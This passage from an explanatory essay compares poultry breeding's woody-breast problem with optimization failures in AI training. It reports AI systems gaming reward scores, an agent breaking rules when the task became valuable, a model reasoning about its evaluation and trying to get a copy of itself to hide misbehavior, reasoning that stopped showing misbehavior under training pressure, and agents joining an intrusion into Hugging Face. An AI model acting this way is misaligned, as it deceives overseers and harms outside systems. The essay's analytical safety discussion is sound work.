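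A reassuring correlation can mislead in both fields. In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, attempts with a higher score also tended to do better on the true goal, even where optimization had lowered true performance. Similarly, past selection for yield may have raised the risk of woody breast even if the genetic correlation between yield and woody breast is low. The French team's finding of no conflict between meat quality and quantity may have been right for its 2.1 kg birds, but it was a poor guide to much heavier ones.

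Adding the missing goal is not always enough. Brennan and colleagues analyze agents that use fixed weights to balance a task against a rule of conduct. If the task becomes valuable enough, the agent breaks the rule, even where people never want it broken. A breeder's weighted ranking has the same weakness. In the invented example with weights of 3 for breast yield and 2 for sound legs, a cock with breeding values of +4 and −3 would score 12 − 6 = 6 and outrank the winner, who scored 5, despite passing on much worse legs.

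Aviagen avoids this by refusing to breed from any bird with a leg defect. AI developers can likewise forbid an action outright, but Brennan's team warns that a mistaken prohibition is harmful. For example, a breeder who excluded every family with any white striping might have almost no birds left to breed from.

The same model suggests that an agent that has learned to follow a rule can gradually unlearn it if developers then train it only on the task. A breeding company that stopped selecting against woody breast but kept selecting for yield would face a similar risk. The evidence for AI is limited because it comes from mathematics and experiments with small neural networks.

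The comparison with AI is weaker for thresholds. Susceptibility to woody breast may rise steadily even if the condition seems to appear suddenly, and measuring firmness would reveal that rise early. In the traffic task, by contrast, larger systems switched to a different strategy, and there may have been no gradual change to measure. The accuracy of Deng's simulation suggests that at least some failures in AI training can be predicted from smaller runs. However, the simulation was fitted to runs in which the researchers already knew the loophole and could count the cheating.

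### Where they differ

A clean test result is less reassuring for an AI system than for a chicken fillet, because an AI system can behave differently when it detects a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

Selection can still make a test less reliable without the chickens being aware of it. If a company breeds only from families whose breasts feel soft, it may favor birds with less muscle damage, or birds whose damage is harder to feel. Brennan and colleagues cite an AI experiment with a comparable result, in which researchers penalized misbehavior visible in a model's written reasoning. With strong enough training, the model still misbehaved, but its written reasoning no longer showed it.

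One safeguard for both breeders and AI developers is to keep a second measurement out of selection or training. A breeder could select on firmness and check a sample of fillets under the microscope. METR praises OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol on its written reasoning, which leaves that reasoning more useful as a check.

AI training is also much faster than breeding, where a generation takes about eight months. Deng's team completed 325 training runs in about 9,000 processor-hours, or about 28 hours per run on a single processor. Those models were small, and leading models take far more computing power to train. But developers can save copies during training and return to an earlier one to try different settings, while a breeder can return to the birds of 2000 only if someone has kept that line alive.

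Restoring an earlier copy of an AI system does not undo harm outside the laboratory. According to Brennan's team, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during an evaluation in the summer of 2026. OpenAI could stop using those agents, but that would not reverse the intrusion.

Breeding is also limited to the genetic differences that already exist among the birds, apart from rare new mutations. Training changes a model's parameters directly and needs no population of different models, but reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a model cheats in 1 percent of its answers, the chance that it cheats at least once is 15 percent in 16 attempts and 47 percent in 64. This may be why cheating took over sooner when models wrote more answers per problem, as Deng and colleagues found.

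### Why one failure cannot give a rate

Woody breast is worth comparing with AI training because it is a case where optimization went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Someone looking for a failure among 100 optimization programs would find one whether 5 or 60 of them had failed.

An estimate of how often optimization fails has to count the successes too. Pan and colleagues found failures with 5 of 9 scores, and *Countdown-Code* found them in 2 of 8 models, but these samples are tiny and not random, so neither result can be applied to AI training in general. Even if the samples were random, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 86 percent in the first case and 3 to 65 percent in the second. Pan's team also deliberately made all nine scores flawed.

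Researchers could list every major trait that livestock breeders have selected for and check each breeding program for the same set of possible harms. They would have to choose the programs and harms without regard to which programs had gone badly. Deep pectoral myopathy would count as a harm that breeders later reduced, and a trait that improved without measurable damage would count as a success. The survey could estimate how often breeding has serious side effects, but the estimate would still be a poor one for AI because training differs from breeding.
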